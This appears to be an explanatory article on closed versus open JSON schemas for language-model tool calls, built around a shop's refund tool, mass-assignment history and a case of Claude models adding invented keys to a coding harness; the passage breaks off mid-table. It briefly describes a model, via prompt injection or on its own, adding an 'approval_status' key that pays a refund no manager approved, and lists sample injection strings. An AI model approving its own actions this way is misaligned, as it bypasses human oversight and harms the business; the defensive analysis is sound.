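# Strict allow-list schemas for LLM tool calls: why they reject undeclared keys, and what the rigidity costs

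## What is a tool call, and what does its schema check?

A large language model takes in text and produces text. To let it look up an order or send money, developers connect it to ordinary software through tool calls. A tool call is a request, written by the model, that names a tool and gives its arguments, usually as a JSON object. JSON is a plain-text data format, and a JSON object is a set of entries, called fields, between curly braces. Each field has a name, called its key, and a value.

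Before software acts on a tool call, it can compare the arguments with a schema, a written description of the arguments the tool takes. A strict allow-list schema names every key and value format the tool accepts, and the software rejects everything else. JSON Schema, the standard language for such descriptions, allows unlisted keys unless the tool's author forbids them. Forbidding them catches some mistakes before they cost money, but it also rejects some calls that would have worked.

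### One refund from start to finish

For example, an online shop might run its support assistant on a language model. A customer writes that a mug from order ORD-104233 arrived cracked, and shop policy allows a $25 refund. The shop's refund tool, `issue_refund`, takes an order number (`order_id`), an amount in cents (`amount_cents`), a `reason` and an optional `note`. A program called the harness sits between the model and the tool. It offers the model its tools, checks its calls, runs them and returns the results.

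1. The harness sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools. Each entry in the list holds the tool's name, a description in ordinary English and a schema for the arguments.
2. The model writes the name `issue_refund` and a JSON object of arguments, and stops there.
3. The harness turns that text into data and checks it against the schema. The code that does the checking is a validator.
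4. If the call passes, the harness runs the refund function, and $25 leaves the shop's account.
5. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which writes either a reply to the customer or another tool call.

OpenAI's guide to function calling (its other name for tool calling) describes much the same loop and gives refunds for lost orders as a typical use. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives the tool's schema before the call and the result after it, but not the tool's code.

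Step 3 is easy to leave out. The sample code in OpenAI's guide parses the arguments and passes them to the function without checking them. The written rules are stricter for tools that someone else provides through MCP, the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which tool servers publish tools and schemas to agents. Under MCP, the harness fetches the list of tools with a `tools/list` message and runs one with `tools/call`. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires the server to validate all tool inputs. The server should report a failed check as a tool result with an error flag, so that the model has the error details and can try again.

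### Nothing in the model guarantees the shape

The model writes the arguments in step 2 as a string of text. It has read the schema, because the provider inserts the tool definitions into the prompt (OpenAI bills them as input tokens). But the schema only influences what the model writes next, as the rest of the prompt does. In *Better Models*, the programmer Ronacher (2026) describes a model without further constraints as "merely following a learned convention."

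OpenAI describes its models' default adherence to a schema as "best effort." Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. By default, the company's model Claude might supply the string `"2"` or `"two"` instead. Both companies also offer a strict mode, which prevents the model from generating text that would break the schema.

The convention holds quite well, judging by *Measuring tool input schema fidelity*, a test Ola Hungerford ran for research-hub. She gave 24 models six tool schemas, each built around a different and sometimes difficult feature of JSON Schema, and ran 20 trials for each pairing. Most of the calls matched their schema, but the failures were unevenly spread. Two Qwen models wrote invalid arguments for one schema every time, and gemma-4-31b wrote valid arguments for that schema in 65% of trials with a helpful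 prompt and in none with a more natural one. Hungerford also checked whether one hosting company's good scores came from hidden enforcement. She told the model to break the schema, and the invalid output came through, so the good scores reflected models reading and following the schema. The test prompts mostly supplied values that already fit, so the rates are upper bounds.

### The schema of issue_refund

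Here is the tool's full definition, in the form an MCP server would publish:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund all or part of a paid order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{6}$" },
      "amount_cents": { "type": "integer" },
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "late", "not_received", "other"]
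      },
      "note": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The JSON Schema is the part under `inputSchema`, which OpenAI calls `parameters` and Anthropic calls `input_schema`. It checks a call using six keywords, several of which behave in ways a reader might not expect. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2022) gives the exact rules for `type`, `enum`, `pattern` and `required`.

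- `type` fixes the kind of value: string, number, boolean, null, array or object. It also accepts `integer`, which covers any number with a zero fractional part. That has an awkward consequence for money. If the model thinks in dollars and writes `25.00`, the value counts as the integer 25, the call passes, and the customer gets 25 cents.
- `properties` pairs each known key with a schema for its value. It has no effect on a key that is absent, and none on a key it doesn't list.
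- `required` lists the keys that must be present. `note` is missing from the list, so the model may leave it out. Writing `"note": null` is different from leaving it out: the key is then present, and the call fails because null is not a string.
- `enum` lists the permitted values. `"damaged"` passes and `"broken"` fails.
- `pattern` tests a string against a regular expression, a compact notation for text patterns. The one above demands `ORD-` and six digits. The `^` and `$` tie it to the start and end of the string, and they matter because JSON Schema doesn't add them. Without them, `"ORD-104233 and also ORD-104234"` would pass, since a match anywhere in the string is enough.
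- `additionalProperties` governs every key that `properties` doesn't list. Setting it to `false` shuts them all out.

A validator uses only the schema and the call to decide whether the call is valid. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft for a future version of the standard, describes a schema as rules that determine whether any possible JSON document belongs to a set, without looking up outside data. The pattern can therefore establish that `ORD-104233` looks like an order number, but the code behind the tool has to check whether the order exists and whether the shop has already refunded it.

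### Open and closed objects

Without the line `"additionalProperties": false`, a schema still looks like a complete list of the keys a tool accepts, but it no longer rejects undeclared ones. Under the core specification, JSON Schema (2022), a validator tests the value of each key not covered by `properties` or `patternProperties`, which describes keys by regular expression, against the schema in `additionalProperties`. Omitting `additionalProperties` has the same effect as setting it to an empty schema, which every value satisfies. The value `false` is a schema that no value satisfies, so any leftover key makes the whole call invalid.

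An undeclared key is a key in a tool call that the tool's schema does not list. An open schema accepts undeclared keys, and a closed schema rejects them in every object.

An open schema can let through a misspelled key that a strict schema would reject. In an example from the specification, someone has typed `daat` instead of `data`. The open schema accepts the document and ignores the misspelled key, while the strict schema rejects it. For `issue_refund`, the open schema's result depends on which key the model gets wrong. If the model writes `order` instead of `order_id`, even the open schema rejects the call, because a required key is missing. If it writes `notes` instead of `note`, the open schema accepts the call, and a tool that reads only `note` loses the text without any error.

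Published examples include both open and closed schemas. In the MCP specification, the sample tools that take arguments, such as a weather lookup, have open schemas. The specification recommends closed schemas for tools that take no arguments, because an open schema would accept any object. OpenAI's strict mode requires `additionalProperties: false` on every object in a schema.

"Every object" matters because closing an object does nothing to the objects inside it. Suppose the shop turns `note` into an object with its own schema:

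```json
"note": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": { "text": { "type": "string" } }
}
```

The outer object still rejects a `dry_run` key beside `order_id`, but a `dry_run` key inside `note`, next to `text`, passes. The outer `additionalProperties` applies only to keys at its own level, and `note` has no such setting. To reject undeclared keys there too, the schema's author has to write `"additionalProperties": false` again inside `note`. Models do add undeclared keys to nested objects. Ronacher found newer Claude models adding invented keys to the objects inside an `edits` array when calling the file-editing tool of a harness named Pi.

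A related problem arises when a schema is assembled from parts. JSON Schema's *object*, a reference page, gives the example of extending a closed address schema with a required `type` key, using the keyword `allOf` to require that a document satisfy both pieces. No address can pass, because the closed piece rejects any address that has the undeclared `type` key and the new piece rejects any address that lacks it. A newer keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, solves this by taking into account the keys that any of the combined pieces has successfully checked. If the closure is removed from the old piece and `unevaluatedProperties` is set to `false` in the extended schema, the schema rejects only keys that no piece has successfully checked.

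### Three calls, two schemas

Back to the flat version of `issue_refund`, once open and once closed. The first call is the one the shop hopes for:

```json
{ "order_id": "ORD-104233", "amount_cents": 2500, "reason": "damaged" }
```

The second has the amount in quotation marks, which makes it a string:

```json
{ "order_id": "ORD-104233", "amount_cents": "2500", "reason": "damaged" }
```

In the third, the model has added a key that many real command-line programs offer, a switch for rehearsing an action without carrying it out:

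```json
{ "order_id": "ORD-104233", "amount_cents": 2500, "reason": "damaged", "dry_run": true }
```

| Call | Open schema | Closed schema |
|---|---|---|
| All fields as declared | accepts | accepts |
| `amount_cents` is a string | rejects | rejects |
| Undeclared key `dry_run` | accepts | rejects |

An open schema still enforces types, patterns, permitted values and required keys for everything it lists. The two versions differ only on the third call, which the open schema accepts even though the refund function does not define `dry_run`. If the function reads the other three arguments and ignores that one, it pays out $25 on a call that appeared to be meant as a test.

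The second row holds for a validator that follows JSON Schema strictly, but some popular ones are more lenient. Pydantic, a widely used Python library for checking data, tries by default to convert a value to the declared type, though a developer can turn this off. With conversion on, `"2500"` would become the number 2500 and the refund would go ahead. A published schema also may not be applied in full. Hungerford reports that neither the TypeScript nor the Python toolkit for MCP faithfully validates tool inputs against the current version of JSON Schema unless the developer adds a separate validator.

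### Allow-lists, deny-lists and the undeclared key

An allow-list accepts only what it names, while a deny-list accepts everything except what it names. The closed schema is an allow-list for keys, and `enum` is one for values. A deny-list for `issue_refund` might forbid `dry_run` and `currency` but let in every other key, including those its author never thought of. Security engineers tend to prefer allow-lists mainly for this reason.

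A schema defines only which calls are valid. The harness or the tool server can respond to the call containing `dry_run` in four ways.

- **Reject.** The harness runs nothing and returns an error. Pi does this with the invented keys in its editing tool, and tells the model to try again. In Pydantic's *Configuration* the setting is `forbid`, and the error names the offending key and adds "Extra inputs are not permitted."
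- **Drop.** The harness deletes `dry_run` and runs the call with the fields that remain. This is Pydantic's default, under the name `ignore`.
- **Repair.** Something rewrites the call until it fits the schema, and the harness runs the new version. Harness code can do the rewriting, for instance by renaming `notes` to `note`. The model can also do it, working from the validator's error message. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built a demonstration of the second kind around a bank-transfer tool. The validator's error named a missing approval code, the model copied the code from the user's prompt, and the second attempt went through. He recommends a cap on retries and a ban on sending the same failed arguments twice.
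- **Pass through.** The harness hands `dry_run` to the tool along with everything else. Pydantic's `allow` setting keeps such keys in a separate store, by default without checking their values. The effect then depends on the tool's code, which may ignore the key, crash on it, or forward it to a payment service that gives `dry_run` a meaning of its own.

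## Why list what is allowed instead of what is forbidden?

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the case for allow-lists in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on protecting data in shared computers. One of their eight design principles, "fail-safe defaults," was to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," which they credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Universities still teach the principle, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, includes the original page in his security course slides.

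Under this principle, a system refuses everyone access unless they meet conditions its designers have stated. Saltzer and Schroeder gave two reasons. In a large system, the designers will fail to think properly about some files or programs, and refusing access to those is the safer default. They will also make mistakes in the rules they write. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to shut somebody out, which people notice quickly, whereas a mistake in a rule that excludes people tends to let somebody in, which normal use may never reveal. Wagner also says in *Design Principles* that people wrongly denied access will soon report the problem.

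The same reasoning applies to `issue_refund`. Its author can list the four keys the function reads, because they are all in the code, but she has no way to list the keys that would do harm. Which keys those are depends on the code behind the tool, the payment service behind that code, and whatever either team adds next year.

A developer will probably leave something off whichever list she writes. If she leaves `note` off an allow-list, the first call with a note fails, the error message includes the key, and someone adds it to the schema. But if she writes a deny-list and leaves off a key that changes who receives a payment, calls with that key run without an error, and nobody notices the problem until someone checks the accounts.

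This argument assumes that someone notices the refusal and that a wrong refusal does less harm than a wrong acceptance. Tool calls don't always meet these conditions. A person who can't attach a note complains, but a model may leave the note out and carry on, so a shop that doesn't log rejected calls might not learn for months that its schema needs a note field. Wrongly refusing a refund usually does less harm than wrongly accepting one, because the shop can pay a late refund tomorrow but may never recover a wrong one. For a tool that shuts a leaking valve, a wrong refusal could easily do more harm.

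### Two checks that look the same

Programmers can write many checks either way, and the two versions often look equivalent. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, shows this with a number that must lie between zero and 10. Here is the same pair in JavaScript for a refund of between one cent and $500:

```js
const allowed      =   amount >= 1 && amount <= 50000;
const notForbidden = !(amount < 1  || amount > 50000);
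```

The two lines give the same result for every ordinary number but differ when `amount` is the text `"ten dollars"`. JavaScript tries to convert the text to a number, gets `NaN` ("not a number"), and treats every comparison with it as false. The first line therefore rejects the text. The second accepts it because the checks for too small and too large are both false. MDN explains that an allow-list is usually more reliable because it denies values its author didn't consider, which are the ones an attacker will look for.

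### How each kind of list fails

Current security guidance follows the same principle. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes free advice on software security. Its developer checklist *Validate All Inputs* recommends checking data types with an allow-list rather than a deny-list, and rejecting any input that fails a check. Version 4 of OWASP's verification standard requires "positive validation" of all input, which means allow-listing, and separately requires checking structured data against a defined schema. A closed schema with tight rules for its values meets both requirements.

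MITRE, a US nonprofit, runs a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and it has an entry for each kind of list. MITRE's *CWE-184* covers deny-lists that leave something out. The real cases in it are often very simple:

- A web application blocked addresses that used `http` and `https` but forgot `ftp`.
- Another product blocked `.EXE` files and accepted `.LNK` files, which are Windows shortcuts.
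- An API for generating text with language models had a deny-list for file paths that lacked the backslash, the Windows folder separator. Attackers could delete any file on a Windows machine.
- An AI agent platform overlooked paths with `/./` in the middle, and its deny-list then failed to stop attackers from running operating system commands.

MITRE gives several reasons why deny-lists have gaps. The same character can be encoded in too many ways for anyone to list them all. Developers also tend to write these lists as a quick fix and include only the best-known bad inputs. The gaps are then hard to find by testing, because the list blocks the well-known attacks but not a small variation on them. MITRE advises using deny-lists only to spot suspicious activity, and relying for protection on mechanisms that identify good input. Its standard wording, which Radical Notion's *CWE-94* reproduces,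 applies to keys as well as values, because it includes "missing or extra inputs" among the properties developers should consider, along with length, type and range.

The companion entry, MITRE's *CWE-183*, covers allow-lists that let in something unsafe. In several of its examples, attackers escaped a sandbox, a program meant to confine untrusted code, by using functions on the approved list. The `issue_refund` schema has this weakness too. It accepts any integer for `amount_cents`, so 250000000 and -2500 pass along with 2500. Depending on the payment code, a negative refund might charge the customer.

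The difference that Saltzer and Schroeder described applies only to omissions. If a schema's author leaves a legitimate key off an allow-list, she hears about it. If she allows too much, nobody complains, so the mistake goes unnoticed just as a gap in a deny-list does, and `additionalProperties: false` doesn't catch it.

### Keys that write to the database

An undeclared key does the most damage when the code behind a tool copies everything it receives into a database record. Security engineers call this flaw mass assignment.

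Suppose the shop decides that a manager must approve every refund. The tool now creates a record with an `approval_status`, which starts as `pending`, and a nightly job pays every refund whose status is `approved`. The schema doesn't list `approval_status`, because the model shouldn't set it. To save typing, the programmer fills in the record with a loop:

```python
def issue_refund(args):
    refund = Refund(approval_status="pending")
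    for key, value in args.items():
        setattr(refund, key, value)
    refund.save()
```

The loop works as intended for the four declared keys. Then the model sends this call:

```json
{
  "order_id": "ORD-104233",
  "amount_cents": 48000,
  "reason": "damaged",
  "approval_status": "approved"
}
```

The loop replaces `pending` with `approved`, and that night the shop pays out $480 that no manager has seen. The model may have added the key because a customer's message contained an instruction to do so, an attack called prompt injection. Or it may have read that refunds need approval and supplied the approval itself. In either case, a closed schema rejects the call before the loop runs.

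Web developers know the problem well because many web frameworks do this copying automatically. OWASP's *Mass Assignment Cheat Sheet* gives the example of an account form with fields for a user ID, a password and an email address. The record behind the form also has an `isAdmin` field, so a visitor who adds `isAdmin=true` to the request becomes an administrator. Adobe's *Mass assignment* describes a worse case, in which a page lets people edit their first and last names. The code copies all the submitted data into the user object, then uses that object's `id` to choose which database row to update. An attacker who adds an `id` can overwrite somebody else's account.

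OWASP lists three remedies: allow-list the safe fields, block the sensitive ones, or copy the input into a separate object that has only the editable fields. Blocking `approval_status` would stop the $480 refund. But if another team adds a `payout_account` column next spring, the deny-list won't block it, and nothing will alert the list's author. The allow-list of four keys will need no edit. MITRE's catalogue includes a real product whose list of protected variables omitted a dangerous one, which let outsiders modify it.

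A function that reads its four arguments by name and ignores the rest is safe from mass assignment even if its schema is open. *API 06:2019 — Mass assignment*, a guide based on OWASP's list of API risks, recommends both avoiding automatic copying of incoming data into internal objects and defining precise schemas that are enforced at runtime. A shop that connects its assistant to another company's tool server can't see how that server's code handles arguments, so a closed schema may be the only one of these two protections it can check.

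### GitHub, March 2012

The best-known mass assignment attack was on GitHub, the code-hosting site. GitHub ran on Ruby on Rails, a web framework that by default copied any submitted parameter into the matching record. Users could register public keys, which are login credentials unrelated to JSON keys, and each public key's record included its owner's user ID. Users were not supposed to change that ID, but the server accepted a new value. ICS-CSIRT's *CVE-2012-2055*, an entry in the public register of security flaws, identifies the parameter as `public_key[user_id]`.

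According to GitHub's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2012), a user called homakov opened an issue in the Rails project about how common mass assignment was. A day later, he privately reported a vulnerability to GitHub, which GitHub fixed. Two days after that, he exploited another one without warning. The attack happened at 8:49 a.m. Pacific time, according to GitHub's *Public Key Security Vulnerability and Mitigation*. Seifried (2012) forwarded that notice to a security mailing list the same day, March 4, in *Ruby on Rails github compromise*.

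Homakov added his own public key to the Rails organization's account, which let him push a new file to the Rails project. GitHub suspended him and released a fix at 9:53. GitHub found from its logs that he had compromised three accounts, two of them apparently as trial runs. It said the root cause was "a failure to properly check incoming form parameters." It later found no malicious intent and restored his account.

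Rails already had ways to prevent this. 8th Light's *What Good are Strong Parameters?* traces them from `attr_protected`, a deny-list of attributes that requests couldn't set, to `attr_accessible`, an allow-list of those they could. But developers had to remember to use them, and if they used neither, a request could set any attribute. LWN, a news site for Linux and free software, quoted a critic who said the flaw had affected some of the world's most experienced Rails developers, so ignorance seems an unlikely explanation. The Rails team changed the default within the month.

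spastorino (2012), in *[ANN] Rails 3.2.3 has been released!*, announced on March 30 that the allow-list setting was on by default, but only for newly created applications, so that upgrades wouldn't break existing ones. Applications that already had the flaw kept it until their developers acted. The longer-term fix was strong parameters, which the creator of Rails announced in *Strong parameters* (dhh, 2012). The code that handles a request has to name the keys it permits, as in `permit(:name, :age)`. If a developer forgets, Rails raises an error when the unfiltered data reaches the record. The plan was to make this the default in Rails 4.0.

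A security bug in 2013 affected the older block-list, `attr_protected`, but did not affect applications that used the older allow-list, `attr_accessible`. The programmer Klabnik reported that a faulty regular expression let attackers set attributes that `attr_protected` was supposed to block.

Rails adopted a less strict rule than a closed schema. In an example from the current Ruby on Rails documentation, a request contains a name, an age and `role: "admin"`, and the code permits only the first two. Rails drops the role and saves the rest. By default it logs the dropped key during development and testing but not in production, although a setting makes it raise an error instead. Dropping the key is enough to stop mass assignment, since `approval_status` never reaches the record. But if `dry_run` were dropped, the shop would still pay out the $25.

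### Bad strings against one pattern

The same choice comes up for values. Suppose the refund tool uses `order_id` to look up an order in a database and open the matching receipt file. The schema accepts only values that match one pattern, `^ORD-[0-9]{6}$`, which means `ORD-` followed by six digits. A developer could instead block the strings that attackers are known to use: a single quotation mark or a semicolon, which can turn part of a value into a database command; `--`, which starts a database comment; `../`, which moves up out of a folder; and `<script`, which starts code in a web page.

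| Value of `order_id` | List of bad strings | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| `ORD-104233` | accepts | accepts |
| `'; DROP TABLE orders; --` | rejects | rejects |
| `..\..\backups` | accepts | rejects |
| `%` | accepts | rejects |
| `ORD-104234`, another customer's order | accepts | accepts |

The third value uses backslashes to climb out of a folder, much as in the language-model API from MITRE's catalogue. The fourth, `%`, is a SQL wildcard that would match every order in the shop if the developer wrote the lookup with `LIKE`. The pattern rejects both values even if the person who wrote it knew of neither trick. To catch them with the deny-list, the developer would have to add the backslash, the percent sign, the encoded forms of each, and whatever special characters the next database uses.

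The last row shows that a correctly formatted value can still be the wrong one. The pattern can also accept a badly formatted value. In Python's regular expressions, `$` matches just before a newline at the end of a string as well as at the very end, so a validator built on them accepts `ORD-104233` followed by a newline. Adding `"maxLength": 10` to the schema prevents this, because a real order number has exactly ten characters.

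This works for order numbers because they have a simple format, which the `note` field lacks. MITRE gives the surname O'Reilly as an example of a valid value that can still break a database command. A deny-list that includes the apostrophe would reject the name, while an allow-list for names or notes has to accept it. Protecting the customer and the shop therefore depends on the code that builds the database command, which must treat the apostrophe as text. For this reason, GitHub's *Validate all the things* (2022) calls input validation "only a secondary defense," even though it recommends the practice above any other single habit.

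### The case for tolerance

The opposite approach, accepting input that deviates from the specification, has a long and successful history. In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's founding standards, wrote a rule into the specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic: "be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Engineers call it the robustness principle, or Postel's law. Hundreds of organisations were going to write their own versions of TCP from the same imperfect document. If each program had closed the connection over every small deviation, much of the network wouldn't have worked.

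The principle also covers future changes. RFC 1122, the 1989 standard for computers on the internet, tells programmers to assume that any list of values in a specification is incomplete. If the specification defines four error codes, software must not break when a fifth arrives. By that standard, the `enum` of four refund reasons in `issue_refund` is a fault, because if the shop adds a fifth reason, the schema will reject it until someone updates the list.

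The equivalent for keys is the "must ignore" rule, which requires a receiver to ignore fields it doesn't recognise and process the rest. Web browsers skip HTML tags they don't recognise, so HTML could gain new tags without breaking old browsers. OAuth 2.0, a security protocol for granting one service access to another, requires authorization servers to ignore request parameters they don't recognise. RFC 7493, Tim Bray's 2015 profile of JSON for internet protocols, recommends the rule for JSON objects and describes the opposite policy as generally too restrictive and brittle.

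Martin Fowler, a writer on software design, gave similar advice in *Tolerant Reader* (2011). A program that reads data from another service should take the elements it needs, ignore the rest, and assume as little as possible about the structure. For example, it should search for `order` elements anywhere in an XML document instead of following a fixed path through `order-history` and `order-list`. The other service can then reorganise its data without breaking every program that reads it.

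The objection is serious for the refund tool. If the model sends a correct order number, amount and reason, plus a `customer_language` key that affects nothing, a closed schema rejects the whole call, and the customer with the cracked mug has to wait for the refund. Across every tool and every version mismatch between clients and servers, strictness could cause more failures than it prevents. From this point of view, JSON Schema's default of allowing undeclared keys makes sense.

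### What tolerance costs, and where it still works

In *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered* (2011), Eric Allman, who wrote the mail server sendmail, argued that the principle came from an internet whose members mostly cooperated, and that software now has to treat its input as possibly hostile. He also thought that liberal receivers had let sloppy senders multiply. He recommended a middle course rather than abandoning the principle. RFC 1122 had already told programmers in 1989 to assume that the network was full of malicious senders. It called for software that survived bad input, which is compatible with refusing to act on it.

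Martin Thomson and David Schinazi developed the point about sloppy senders in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023), published by the Internet Architecture Board. When a program with a bug sends slightly wrong messages and tolerant receivers accept them, its developers never find out. Other programs come to depend on the wrong form. Eventually new receivers have to accept it too, and the bug becomes part of the protocol in practice. Thomson and Schinazi instead recommend reporting unspecified conditions as errors, so that faults get attention, and keeping the specification up to date so that it covers what people need to send. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's argument about noticing mistakes to reliability instead of access.

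This could happen to `issue_refund`. Suppose the server quietly accepts `notes` as well as `note`. Developers copy working calls, some with the wrong key, into prompts and examples. When the shop later moves to a new server that follows the published schema, those notes disappear or the calls fail, and nobody remembers why the old calls worked.

The "must ignore" rule is also safe only if the rest of the message means the same without the ignored field, so a harness can safely drop `customer_language` but not `dry_run`. Some formats let the sender mark which additions matter. In the certificates that secure websites, for example, each extension is marked as critical or non-critical. Software may skip an unknown non-critical extension, but it must reject the whole certificate if an unknown extension is critical. Tool calls have no such flag unless the schema provides one, and without it the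 harness can't tell from an undeclared key whether dropping it would change what the model asked for.

Tool calls also differ from the situation Postel faced, in which senders and receivers shared only a written specification and a rejected sender might need a new software release before it could try again. A model already has the schema when it writes a call, and it can correct a rejected call within seconds. Rejection is therefore much less disruptive, though still a drawback, and the advantage shrinks if the model's copy of the schema is out of date.

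Much of the case for tolerance still holds. Fowler's reader takes only the elements it needs, so it is an allow-list that drops unknown keys, as Rails now does by default. It would never have copied `approval_status` into a refund. Fowler's advice and a closed schema differ on whether to drop an undeclared key or reject the call, and the right choice depends on what the message is for. Fowler was writing about programs that read data. When the harness reads the result of a refund, it should ignore an extra `processed_at` field, which is probably harmless. But when it is about to send $25, it should reject a call with an extra key, because that key may be a condition on the payment.

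RFC 1122's warning about incomplete lists also applies, but the shop can heed it without an open schema. The `enum` already has `other` for refund reasons the shop will think of later. If the shop needs a new key, it can add one to the schema that the model receives.

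## Why do models send undeclared keys, and what should happen to the call?

A conventional program that calls `issue_refund` sends the same keys every time, so its author can fix a wrong key once. A language model generates each call separately, so its tenth call can contain a key that the first nine did not. How to handle that call depends partly on why the model added the key. The best-documented case comes from Pi, the open-source coding harness whose editing tool rejects invented keys.

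### Stray keys in Pi's edit tool

Pi's edit tool replaces passages of text in a file. A call gives the file under `path` and a list of replacements under `edits`. Each replacement is an object with two keys, `oldText` and `newText`. In July 2026 Ronacher spent two days finding out why newer Claude models were adding more. A failing call looked roughly like this:

```json
{
  "path": "shop/refunds.py",
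  "edits": [
    {
      "oldText": "LIMIT = 40000",
      "newText": "LIMIT = 50000",
      "requireUnique": true
    }
  ]
}
```

Over repeated trials, Ronacher collected sixteen invented keys, among them `matchCase`, `forceMatchCount`, `in_file`, `cost` and `notes`. Some calls had a second, empty pair, `oldText2` and `newText2`. One had a key named `event.0.additionalProperties`, which looks like part of a schema checker's output. In the invalid calls he inspected, `oldText` and `newText` were correct to the byte, but Pi rejected the calls anyway and the model had to write them again.

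Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 did this, but none of Anthropic's older models did. Ronacher left out Claude Fable because he suspected that Anthropic's classifiers might silently switch him to Opus. He couldn't yet use GPT-5.6, but he saw no such regression in any other model for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The failure depended heavily on the conversation so far. A fresh request to edit a file never triggered it. It occurred only in some long sessions in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then composed an edit of several lines. Ronacher could reproduce it only with transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis. When he continued Baudis's session, Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time. Removing the thinking blocks (the model's earlier reasoning, which the harness sends back with the history) halved the rate. Strict mode, which stops the model from writing a key the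 schema doesn't list, reduced it to zero in his runs.

These rough figures come from one user's session, so they don't give a failure rate for Claude in general. They show that a leading model of mid-2026 could read a two-key schema, do the difficult part of the task correctly and still break the schema.

According to Pi's *Changelog*, version 0.86.0 later turned on a setting called "strict-prefer" by default for the edit tool and four other built-in tools. The name suggests that Pi uses strict mode when a provider offers it and goes without it otherwise. The entry gives no reason for the change, but strict mode removed the stray keys for Ronacher. Later releases added Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The new default probably hides the problem, so ordinary use of Pi no longer reveals much about whether those models would still invent keys without strict mode.

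### Training in a lenient harness

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that the models learned the habit in training. He thinks the newer models practised in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding harness, or in something very similar. Such practice is usually reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

Claude Code is closed-source, but Ronacher read the compressed code that Anthropic ships to users. He found that it quietly repairs many malformed calls and deletes unexpected keys. If a model trains in a harness like that, a call with a stray key still edits the file and earns the reward, so training does little to discourage the key.

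Ronacher also guesses at why the keys take the form they do. Claude Code's flat edit tool takes `file_path`, `old_string`, `new_string` and an optional `replace_all`, so Opus may have learned that an edit can end with one optional field. Pi's schema has no such field, so the model has no trained name for it and produces a plausible one each time. The stray keys appeared just after the model had closed a `newText` string that could run to several hundred tokens. At that point it has to write either a closing brace or a comma and another key, and he thinks its next token is least certain there.

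The hypothesis explains the correct payloads, the position of the extra keys, the variety of their names, and why older models don't have the problem. But nobody outside Anthropic can check how it trained the models. Ronacher had also found that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools, even though Anthropic released that model in November 2025, months after Claude Code. So training alongside Claude Code can't be enough to cause the habit, although more of that training might be. Continuing Baudis's session with a flat version of Pi's tool would test the hypothesis. If Ronacher is right, the stray keys should become rarer.

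The general mechanism is plausible whatever happened at Anthropic, because many tests of AI agents check only the final result. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline assistant, run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that cancelled a customer's two duplicate bookings. The benchmark gave it full marks because the database ended in the right state. The paper's own tool, AgentPex, compares each step with the rules in the prompt, and it found four messages that broke them by combining a tool call with text for the customer. A training process that used only the benchmark's score would have rewarded those messages along with the rest of the run.

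Tolerant receivers let a sender's bug survive, as RFC 9413 warns. If Ronacher is right, reinforcement learning can also make the bug more common, and every other harness that uses the model then has to deal with it.

Simon Willison, a programmer who commented on Ronacher's post the same day, asked whether harnesses such as Pi should now include several edit tools and offer each model the one it handles best. Claude's edit tool searches for text and replaces it, while OpenAI trains its models on a patch format. Offering several tools is feasible for file editing, which every coding model is trained on. The shop can't do the same for `issue_refund` because it can't know which refund tools, if any, a model was trained on.

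### Other ways a stray key gets in

A model can also copy a key from earlier in the conversation. Pi's edit tool used to accept a single replacement at the top level as well as a list under `edits`. *npm @mariozechner/pi-coding-agent 0.63.2*, the notes for the release that made `edits` the only accepted form, attributes the change to invalid calls caused by the mixture of forms. Old sessions were still full of calls in the old form, so Pi added a step for people resuming them that moves a top-level `oldText` and `newText` into `edits` before validation.

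Pi later fixed a related fault. When a user switched models partway through a session, Pi used to pass the old model's thinking blocks to the new one as ordinary text, and the new model could start writing its own reasoning into its visible answers. Pi now drops those blocks. Both changes fit Ronacher's finding that removing thinking blocks halved the failures, though he doesn't explain why.

Similar tools may also confuse the model. *Try, Check and Retry* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that models fill in arguments less well when several tools have similar purposes but different parameters. If the shop also had an `issue_store_credit` tool with an `expires_on` key, the model might send `expires_on` with a refund. The paper reports tests of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on a standard benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Accuracy fell from 59.88% to 43.30%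 as the number of tools on offer rose from 10 to 50. The drop supports the conjecture only loosely, because it reflects every kind of mistake, including choosing the wrong tool.

Sometimes an undeclared key carries something the user stated or asked for. If a customer writes that she paid in euros, the model may add `"currency": "EUR"` because the schema has no field for currency. If a support manager types "check what a refund would do first," the model may add `"dry_run": true`.

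Most tests don't count undeclared keys separately, so it is hard to say how common they are. BFCL marks each call in its single-turn tasks right or wrong by comparing the whole call with a reference answer. AgentPex checks the arguments in 424 recorded conversations from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but the checks Sharma and colleagues list cover types, bounds and required parameters. Hungerford's trials also measured whole calls. A developer who wants a rate for her own tool will have to log rejected calls and count those with undeclared keys.

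### The same four responses, three different keys

The harness can reject a call with an undeclared key, drop the key, repair the call, or pass everything through to the tool. Each option works well for some keys. In the table, the call is for the usual $25 refund, with one field added.

| Extra field | Drop | Repair | Pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
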